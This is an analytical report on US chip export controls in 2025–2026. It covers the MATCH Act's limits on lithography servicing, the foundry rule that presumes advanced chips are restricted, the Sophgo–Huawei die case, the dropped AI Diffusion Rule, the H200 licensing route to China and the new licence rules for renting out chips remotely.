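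According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that ignored the new rules could face fines, asset seizure or the loss of American technology. ASML would struggle to replace its light sources quickly, so it would probably comply even if its government objected.

If the ally later adopted matching controls, officials could lift the American ones. If officials then concluded that the ally had weakened its controls, they would have to restore the American ones within 60 days.

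This gives allied governments a reason to act. ASML would lose the same sales either way, but under Dutch controls it would apply to its own government for licences. The Netherlands made a similar choice over two immersion models in 2024. The original bill offers allies little else in return. Both versions direct officials to consider what incentives might persuade allies, but provide none.

### From committee to the defence bill

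The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Congress passes that act every year, so it often includes measures that might not get a vote on their own.

The House passed its defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A package of Senate amendments included a stronger version of the MATCH Act than the House committee's. The Trump administration had not taken a public position on the chip measures by mid-July, according to an article on the website of Senator Banks's office (2026).

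On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that the House released its own draft the same day, with identical wording on export controls. Both texts include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. The deadline for allies would be 150 days, as in the original bill. Servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories would require a licence, factories in China with non-Chinese owners would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years.

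*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites McGuire's view that negotiators softened the MATCH Act. He said the act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that can now go to China.

Neither chamber had voted on the negotiated bill by 9 December, though a House vote was possible that week. If the president signed it on 20 December, the allies' deadline would be 19 May 2027. If it did not become law before the new Congress met in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

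### Why servicing matters

Lithography machines need regular maintenance. The laser in an immersion machine fires up to 6,000 pulses a second, and the chamber that produces them eventually wears out. Intense light gradually damages the optics. The stage that carries the wafer must be accurate to within a few nanometres while moving at high speed, so engineers have to recalibrate it and replace worn parts. They also install software and adjust the machine to suit each factory's process.

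The House bills define servicing to include all of this work, as well as training and advice, whether engineers provide it in person or remotely. ASML can now give much of this help without a Dutch licence. The original bill would end such help for every listed machine in Chinese-owned factories, even factories that make only older chips.

How long the machines would keep running depends heavily on spare parts. Suppose a factory has 20 machines, each of which needs one new imported part a year. With 5 spares, the factory would run out after three months, and with 30 it could last a year and a half. Chinese factories have had years to build up stocks, and outsiders do not know how much they hold. A factory can also take parts from idle machines, buy them second-hand or ask a Chinese company to copy them. Copying a pump is much easier than copying a lens, so forecasts depend on which part the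 forecaster expects to fail first.

Estimates also depend on what counts as a working machine. Without expert calibration, a machine may still print patterns but align them less accurately. That might not matter for a simple chip, but it would for the advanced chips that Chinese factories print in several exposures.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip needs 30 critical alignments and each succeeds 98 percent of the time. About 55 percent of chips would be good (0.98³⁰). If the success rate for each alignment fell to 96 percent, about 29 percent would be good (0.96³⁰). A small loss of accuracy could thus nearly halve the output of advanced chips while every machine was still running.

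A servicing ban would probably reduce China's production of AI chips before it shut down many machines. Its effect would be smaller if Chinese engineers, some of whom have worked with this equipment for many years, could do most of the calibration themselves.

### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that American companies should not have to give up sales that their foreign competitors can still make. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, complains that American toolmakers face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese ones, while Chinese buyers get around the controls through front companies. The bill's sponsors promise a "level playing field" in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Baumgartner's office.

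This argument is convincing for etching and deposition, but not for lithography, where ASML has no American competitor. The purpose of restricting lithography machines is to limit what China can produce.

A countrywide ban would also make front companies less useful. If no Chinese-owned factory could buy an immersion machine, officials would not have to work out whether a buyer was secretly acting for SMIC. But makers of ordinary chips would lose access too.

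The deadline could help allies act together. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market. With a common date, the Netherlands and Japan would each know the other faced the same choice.

Supporters also want controls that a president cannot easily trade away. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as an attempt to write export controls into law. The Commerce Department suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, and it could not suspend an act of Congress in the same way. But officials would keep a good deal of discretion, because they would decide what to add to the minimum lists and whether an ally's controls were good enough, and they could approve individual sales despite a presumption of denial.

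### The case against it

Opponents object that the United States would be making security policy for other countries. A Dutch company could lose the right to sell a Dutch machine from the Netherlands, even if the Dutch government approved the sale. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter of CSIS believe that the bill's breadth and its approach to diplomacy raise serious questions for European allies. A government that gave way to a public threat might also be less willing to cooperate on later controls, which would seriously harm a policy that depends on allies for inspections and information about buyers.

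IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. The estimate dates from October, before negotiators settled the text in the defence bill, so the loss could be smaller if officials grant some licences for sales and servicing.

ASML has told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire, Stan reports. For example, they could speed up China's efforts to replace foreign machines. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers, who would have a strong reason to help improve the Chinese machines.

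The House bills partly address this problem by focusing on equipment that China cannot yet match. They would also cut off Chinese toolmakers from foreign components, making replacements harder to build. In lithography, where Chinese production is still tiny, these measures would probably cause a long shortage before a competitor to ASML emerged. The risk of losing the market permanently is greater in cleaning, etching and deposition, where Chinese companies are stronger.

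### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. In mid-November it called the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the cabinet opposed "extraterritorial measures and unilateral measures that undermine our sovereignty". Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that he promised to try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress adopted it.

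Sjoerdsma also argued that the bill went too far because it covered technology that cannot make AI chips. His objection is fair for some of the equipment, but immersion lithography machines are harder to separate by use, because those that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips can also make much simpler chips. The Netherlands would prefer to judge each sale separately, which allows more harmless trade but depends on knowing what the buyer will actually do with the equipment.

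The Dutch government has tried to make the dispute a European one. After talks in Brussels on 30 November, Sjoerdsma said he felt supported by large EU countries and by the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, according to ANP's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026). On 4 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise and unnecessary" and announced a letter to Congress. He said several European countries had offered to work with the Netherlands, according to Xinhua's *Dutch trade minister plans U.S. visit to oppose MATCH Act* (2026).

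Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). He arrived on 9 December, the day after negotiators put the MATCH Act in the defence bill.

If the bill passes, European support may not help much. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. Extending it to chip controls would force ASML to break either European or American law. If ASML broke American law, it could lose access to American components, which could stop its production for all customers. European governments could threaten trade measures instead, but they would risk a wider dispute to protect sales by a few companies.

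### Japan and China

Japan would face the same deadline. It would have to start refusing most licences, restrict sales to named chipmakers and control ordinary repairs, or else accept American control over exports by Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. In 2023, some Japanese politicians and business leaders worried that even narrower controls would provoke China.

When senators added the chip measures to their defence bill in July, China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ASML has warned Dutch politicians that China may retaliate. Dutch and Japanese companies would be obvious targets, even if their governments had opposed the act, because they would be the ones withholding machines and repairs.

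## Checks at the factory that makes the chip

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit what factories in China can produce, but a Chinese company can also send its design to a foundry abroad. If the chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list, the foundry needs a US licence to deliver it, so someone has to work out how powerful the chip is before it leaves the factory. Since January 2025, US law has given most of that work to foundries and packaging companies.

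### What a foundry can see

Few companies can make advanced chips, so a designer without a factory has to give one of these companies, called foundries, a file describing the shape of every layer of the chip. The foundry uses this file to make the masks that carry the pattern in a lithography machine. It therefore knows the customer's identity, the die size and the manufacturing process.

The design file is less informative about performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which introduced the foundry rule, notes that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's file, and that performance is hard to judge from a file anyway. The US control list measures performance by multiplying the number of operations a chip does per second by the number of bits in each. The result depends partly on how fast the chip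 runs and which other dies share its package, and another company may do the packaging.

BIS had already tried a simpler test in October 2023, when it told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful.

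### Sophgo's orders and Huawei's processors

In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies and presented them as its own product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

TSMC had made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo. Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of the dies. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million. These figures are consistent with the value of the wafers. If a wafer cost $10,000 and yielded 50 usable dies, $500 million would buy 2.5 million dies. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2.5 million would be enough for 1.25 million processors.

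TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. It also cut ties with other customers over similar concerns. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on 7-nanometre or newer processes. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List. Of the 16, 14 were in China and two in Singapore.

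The case left TSMC facing a possible penalty of $1 billion. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. TSMC might be liable even if it did not know that Huawei was involved, because Sophgo was itself Chinese. If the dies exceeded the performance limit, TSMC would have needed a licence to supply them even for Sophgo's own use. The clearest result of the case so far is the foundry rule, which BIS issued on 16 January 2025.

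### The presumption and how to rebut it

The rule applies to logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or newer process, and to any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. A foundry or packaging company that wants to ship one must presume that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. Unless the company can rebut the presumption, it must follow all the licensing rules for such chips, whatever the customer claims about performance.

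One way to rebut the presumption is to show that an approved or authorised designer designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and MediaTek of Taiwan. Authorised designers are companies with headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries, most of which belong to international export control arrangements. An authorised designer can't be in China or have an ultimate parent there, and must give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

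The other ways depend on the finished package. The foundry can package the chip itself outside China and other places under an arms embargo, or one of 24 approved packaging companies can do it. Whoever packages it must attest that the total transistor count is below a limit.

| Finished package | Before 2027 | 2027 | 2029 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| With high-bandwidth memory | 30 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion |
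| Without high-bandwidth memory | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate limit for 2028. The limits probably rise because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation, while high-bandwidth memory remains a strong sign of an AI chip.

Nobody has to count transistors individually. For each die, the rule uses

approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × area of the die

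The company then adds up the counts for all the dies in the package. The formula uses the density the process can achieve, so a designer can't get under the limit by claiming to have left much of the die empty. But the formula overstates the count when much of the die really is empty.

Packaging companies matter because they know what goes into the finished product. A foundry that ships bare dies can't tell whether the customer will use them individually or join four together. Approved packagers include Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC, so TSMC can make the attestation for chips it packages itself.

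### Two orders under the January 2025 rule

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants a chip for televisions, made on a 7-nanometre process that can fit 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

1. The process is newer than 16 nanometres, so the foundry must presume that this is an AI chip.
2. The designer is Chinese and so can be neither approved nor authorised.
3. The die measures 80 square millimetres, which gives a count of 8 billion transistors.
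4. ASE packages the die by itself in Taiwan and attests that the finished chip is below 30 billion.
5. This rebuts the presumption, so the foundry doesn't need an AI chip licence. It still has to check that no other restriction applies, such as a listing of the customer on the Entity List.

The same company then orders a die of 160 square millimetres with a transistor count of 16 billion, and wants ASE to put two of them in one package with high-bandwidth memory. The package would have 32 billion transistors, so ASE could not make the attestation and the foundry would need a licence. BIS's old warning sign would not have applied to this order, because 32 billion is well below its threshold of 50 billion.

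The customer might instead ask for bare dies and take them to a packaging company that BIS has not approved. The foundry would still need a licence, because no approved company could confirm the final count.

Sophgo's order would probably have needed a licence too. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorised designer. Its dies also ended up beside high-bandwidth memory in a large AI processor, and an honest packager could hardly have attested that this processor was below the limit.

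### The tightening of November 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear how far the foundry rule applied, because the rule amended licence exceptions created by the January 2025 regulation on worldwide chip exports, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House called on officials to make chipmakers check their customers properly.

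BIS's rule on remote computing, which took effect on 19 November 2026, resolved much of the doubt. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule keeps the presumption but leaves fewer ways to rebut it when the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) describes a sharp cut in the use of approved packagers to clear orders from third countries, where Chinese companies could place orders through shell companies. 이 also warns of harm to Samsung's foundry business and to Korean packaging companies.

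TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers while they show that their chips comply (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The pause threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, including some chips made on 16- and 14-nanometre processes that are about a decade old. The television chip in the first example could now be held up, although it has about a quarter of the transistors that the January 2025 rule allowed.

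This is a drawback, because most of these chips have nothing to do with training AI models. It may also send Chinese designers to SMIC, which can make such chips and would gain customers and experience. In the short term, though, SMIC has limited 7-nanometre capacity, and using it for phone and television chips would leave less for Huawei's AI processors.

Taiwanese analysts are less worried about their own industry. SETN's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看* reports that they expect some short-term uncertainty but little real effect, and think TSMC and ASE will benefit from the companies' record of compliance. Strict rules can help a large company if its smaller competitors find the rules harder to follow.

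### American duties and Taiwanese law

The rule makes a Taiwanese company collect information for the US government. Every quarter, a foundry must tell BIS which authorised designers it made presumed or actual AI chips for, and give the product names and quantities. This applies even if the designers are Taiwanese or European and the chips never enter the United States. BIS argues that collecting reports from foundries is simpler than collecting them from their many customers, because only a few foundries can make such chips.

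TSMC's duty to presume that an advanced chip is restricted comes entirely from American law. If the United States withdrew the rule, TSMC could go back to relying on what its customers told it.

Taiwan's own law would only partly replace the American rule. CSIS describes Taiwan as a partial exception among American allies, most of which have no controls on advanced chips for China as a whole. But in June 2026, when its government was considering new curbs, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Leaders in Taipei were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world. Taiwan restricts exports to Huawei by name, but this does little to stop an intermediary that nobody has yet identified.

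A Taiwanese version of the presumption would let local prosecutors bring their own cases and would stay in force if Washington changed its policy. It would also make Taiwan's government responsible for refusing Chinese customers, which it has so far largely been able to leave to the United States.

### The cost to small design firms

The approved list consists mostly of large companies. A new firm can apply if it has credible plans to design chips, but officials consider whether it has a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up can't have. They may also want to inspect its premises. A firm that is turned down can still apply for ordinary licences, but each application takes time and may be refused.

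Authorised status gives small firms in Taiwan and many allied countries an easier but temporary option. BIS postponed the start of restrictions on it from 13 April to 31 December 2026 (BIS, 2026). After that, a designer must apply for full approval and remains authorised for only 180 days after applying. A firm that applied on 4 January 2027 would have until 3 July. If officials had not decided by then, its foundry would have to rely on the transistor count or seek a licence. A start-up in Singapore cannot use authorised status because Singapore is not in the required country groups.

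BIS expected the rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions. It estimated that the other submissions would take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but it is too little to investigate a customer's owners in much depth. A small firm may also have to pay lawyers and change its packaging company.

### What the foundry cannot know

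Foundries must complete a vetting form for each authorised designer. It covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether anyone involved is on a US restricted list, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a customer who pays too much or gives a freight company as the final destination. If an answer raises a concern, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

These questions should catch a careless front company. They are less likely to catch a real design firm with its own engineers and products that secretly orders for someone else. A Chinese buyer could also hide its ownership of a firm in Taiwan or Germany, which would then appear to qualify as an authorised designer. The quarterly reports might help, because officials can compare the reported quantities with what a company of that size could plausibly sell. A foundry sees only its own orders, so it might miss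 a buyer who uses several foundries.

Even an honest designer may not know where its chips will end up. It sells them to server makers and distributors, who resell them, and a data centre that buys them can rent them to someone else. Nvidia is an approved designer, so the foundry check does not stop smugglers from taking its chips to China after they leave the factory.

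## Rules on where finished AI chips may go

Foundry checks do not control where a chip goes after its designer sells it. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced AI chips went with rules covering every country. The Trump administration dropped the rules before companies had to comply and turned to separate deals with governments and companies. In November 2026, it brought back some of the Biden rules' methods.

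### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence, with exceptions, to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. A buyer's access depended mostly on where it was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 places, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain | Almost unlimited for companies based in these places or the United States |
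| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Singapore, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country, plus allowances for approved data centre operators |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia and others | Licences normally refused |

The caps used the control list's performance measure, total processing performance (TPP), counted in trillions. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million units from 2025 to 2027:

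790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips

Each country's cap was fewer chips than a single leading AI developer uses. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Small orders did not count towards the cap. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a licence exception let each buyer outside arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million units of computing power a year, or 1,700 H100s, which was enough for most universities and small companies.

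Large data centres in the middle group would have needed one of two kinds of approved operator. "Universal" operators came from the United States or its close allies and could build in many countries with one authorisation. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied places, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in India without counting towards India's cap. "National" operators could come from the middle group but needed approval for each country. Their allowance in each would have grown to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

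Both kinds of operator had to meet American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers, and report regularly to BIS. These conditions gave the United States some control over chips after delivery, because an operator that broke them could lose its authorisation and therefore its supply of new chips.

### Why the Trump administration dropped it

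Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and American partners and allies. BIS said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

The diplomatic objection was strong. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, although goods move freely between all of them. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle group alongside countries with much looser ties to the United States. Industry also warned that the caps would send buyers to Chinese suppliers. That warning was less convincing in the short term, because Huawei made too few AI chips to meet demand even in China.

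BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026 and noted that it had never enforced the rule. Nobody can therefore say from experience whether the caps would have kept chips from Chinese users, or whether BIS could have counted imports into more than a hundred countries accurately enough to apply the caps.

### The Gulf agreements and the export programme

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the same week that BIS dropped the rule. The United States and the Emirates announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts, enough for a few million chips. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The Emirates also promised to invest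 in American data centres.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each of these Blackwell chips is rated at 36,000 units or more, so each company's allowance was at least 1.26 billion units, over one and a half times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a whole country. G42 could also have exceeded the cap under that rule, as a national operator, but it would have had to meet published conditions.

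When the United States negotiates with one government at a time, it can ask for things that it could not get through a general rule, such as investment or the removal of Chinese equipment. G42 had agreed to remove Huawei hardware before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. But other governments cannot tell from these agreements how many chips they could get or what they would have to do in return, and a later president can change the terms.

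The administration also began to promote chip exports. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to assemble complete AI systems for foreign customers, including chips, servers, networks, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The chips still need any required export licences, so the programme has more effect on who pays for a system and how attractive it is than on who may have it.

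### Chinese companies outside China

Dropping the Diffusion Rule left doubt about an older restriction. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was. The Diffusion Rule had added a worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing it, some exporters seem to have concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy the chips without a licence.

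On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 requirement still applied. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified existing law. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the guidance as closing a loophole that the administration had left open for almost a year, and reports that the number of chips exported in that time is unknown.

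BIS's treatment of earlier sales suggests that the licence requirement had been unclear. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that data centres that had received chips without a valid licence could keep using and servicing them unless BIS decided otherwise. The guidance therefore restricted new purchases but let Chinese subsidiaries keep the computing power they already had.

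### The H200 arrangement

While clarifying these restrictions, the administration also allowed some sales to China itself. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its processing score is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times that of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China.

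BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had normally refused licences for such chips. They would now consider each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 units and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is within both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800, while Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds them, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

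The seller had to certify that American customers could get enough of the product and that making it for China would not take foundry capacity from chips meant for those customers. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller had supplied to customers in the United States.

The chips took an indirect route:

1. TSMC makes and packages the H200 in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia ships it to the United States and pays a 25 percent tariff on import.
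3. An independent American laboratory tests whether it is within the performance limits.
4. Nvidia exports it to the Chinese customer named in the licence.

*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the testing requirement triggers the tariff, because the chips have to enter the United States for the tests and the tariff is due on entry. On a chip with a customs value of $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct charge on sales from the United States to China would have been open to challenge in court. Bringing the chips through the United States also simplifies jurisdiction, because a chip that leaves from an American laboratory is an ordinary American export, which BIS can control without the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

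China's government then limited the trade too. The first H200s arrived only in August 2026, when Beijing began granting import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received the first deliveries.

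AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the following quarter and then stopped. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation, announced the halt on 17 November, and Nvidia left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

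Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets the halt as a decision to stop testing Washington's patience. It also reports that China had been refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia may have given up little. BIS's policy is still to consider licences, and Nvidia could resume sales if both governments allowed them.

### Renting chips abroad

Export law has traditionally covered the movement of goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents a chip abroad does not move it. Until November 2026, a Malaysian operator could usually rent lawfully bought chips to Chinese customers, even though those customers could not have bought them.

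Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes a May 2025 warning from BIS that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List for training models for Chinese customers if those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning applied even if the company had broken no export rule, but it did not cover ordinary commercial training.

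Rented computing may have become very important to Chinese developers. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which American companies are barred from exporting to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the publication that this training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, the developers would not have needed to smuggle chips.

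Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence to supply chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold equals about 758 H100s or 330 B200s.

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. For example, if an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites, each site provides 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold, but BIS would count the combined 15.8 million, which is above it. The operator would then need a licence for its next order of chips, which it would not need if the sites were independent.

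A Chinese developer could respond by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be enough for many small experiments and for running finished models, but training one large model across several sites is slower and harder than training it at one. The rule will therefore probably restrict the largest training runs more than Chinese companies' total use of foreign chips.

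BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows, because it considers them less dangerous. ByteDance and online retailers are among the Chinese companies most likely to benefit. The exemption will be difficult to police because chips used to recommend videos can also be used to train language models.

Chips already abroad are also difficult to regulate, because continuing to rent out an installed chip may involve no new export. Operators that were serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that BIS is relying mainly on operators' need for new chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

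The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports. A Malaysian company building a data centre near Kuala Lumpur therefore now needs a licence for its chips, but Microsoft would not. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions or tighter countrywide controls if a government tolerates evasion.

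Like the Diffusion Rule, these provisions group countries and favour American operators, but they set no numerical caps and leave most countries unrestricted. Even so, the investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, forecasts that they would cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Kress expects other customers' unfilled orders to make up for the loss.

### Bills on remote access

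Members of Congress were already trying to regulate rented chips before the November rule. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the main export control law so that BIS could require a licence for using a controlled item over a network as well as for shipping it. The House left the act out of its defence bill in September 2025 (Akin Gump, *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions*, 2025) but passed it separately in January 2026.

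The defence bill now before Congress would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The department has already done this in part. An act of Congress would give the requirement a firmer legal basis and make it harder to trade away.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers sales to China and other countries of concern, is in the same defence bill and also awaits a vote. It began as a House bill in December 2025, ten days after Trump's H200 announcement. That version would have let Congress review chip sales and vote to block them, much as it can with major arms sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the act included in the Senate's defence bill in July 2026.

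WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) gives the senator's summary of the negotiated text. The act would do three main things:

- It would extend the ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. Shepardson and Freifeld report that this covers Nvidia's Blackwell.
- It would require a licence for each export of advanced chips to those countries and rule out blanket approvals.
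- Before licensing less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing controls on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties gain remote access.

If the president signed the bill on 20 December, the Blackwell ban would last until at least June 2028. The administration's policy already forbids these sales, so the immediate effect would be small. The ban would matter more if the president wanted to offer Blackwell chips to China in a trade deal. Some senators regard that as a real possibility. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press him on the issue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

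Sellers of the H200 now certify to BIS that certain conditions are met. Under the act, the department would certify those conditions to Congress instead. Officials could still approve sales, but they would have to defend those sales to legislators who can question them and cut their budget.

### The case for selling widely

Nvidia has long argued that the United States gains from having the world's developers, including Chinese ones, use American chips. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Much of the argument concerns software. Programmers write AI code for a particular company's chips, and Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has far more users and ready-made tools than its competitors. If Chinese developers had to use Huawei's chips, they would improve Huawei's software, and Huawei could then offer other countries a better product.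 Sales to China also help pay for Nvidia's research.

The Trump administration has applied similar reasoning to the Gulf and to its export programme. A country that cannot get American chips will look for others, and once it has built its data centres and trained its engineers around Chinese equipment, it may be slow to switch back.

Critics reply that computing power is one of the few clear advantages the United States has over China in AI, and that selling chips gives that advantage away. The H200 and newer chips also both need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which are in limited supply, so making more H200s for China can mean making fewer chips for everyone else. Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act, which passed the Senate in 2025, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to countries of concern. WBIW says that the H200 rule adopted the act's core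 principles.

Events in 2026 mostly support the critics on China. Kress said unfilled orders would protect Nvidia's revenue, which implies that the company can sell its chips outside China, at least for now. Keeping China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing's cooperation, which it has largely withheld. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. Chinese companies may buy American chips while domestic ones are scarce, then stop when they no longer need them.

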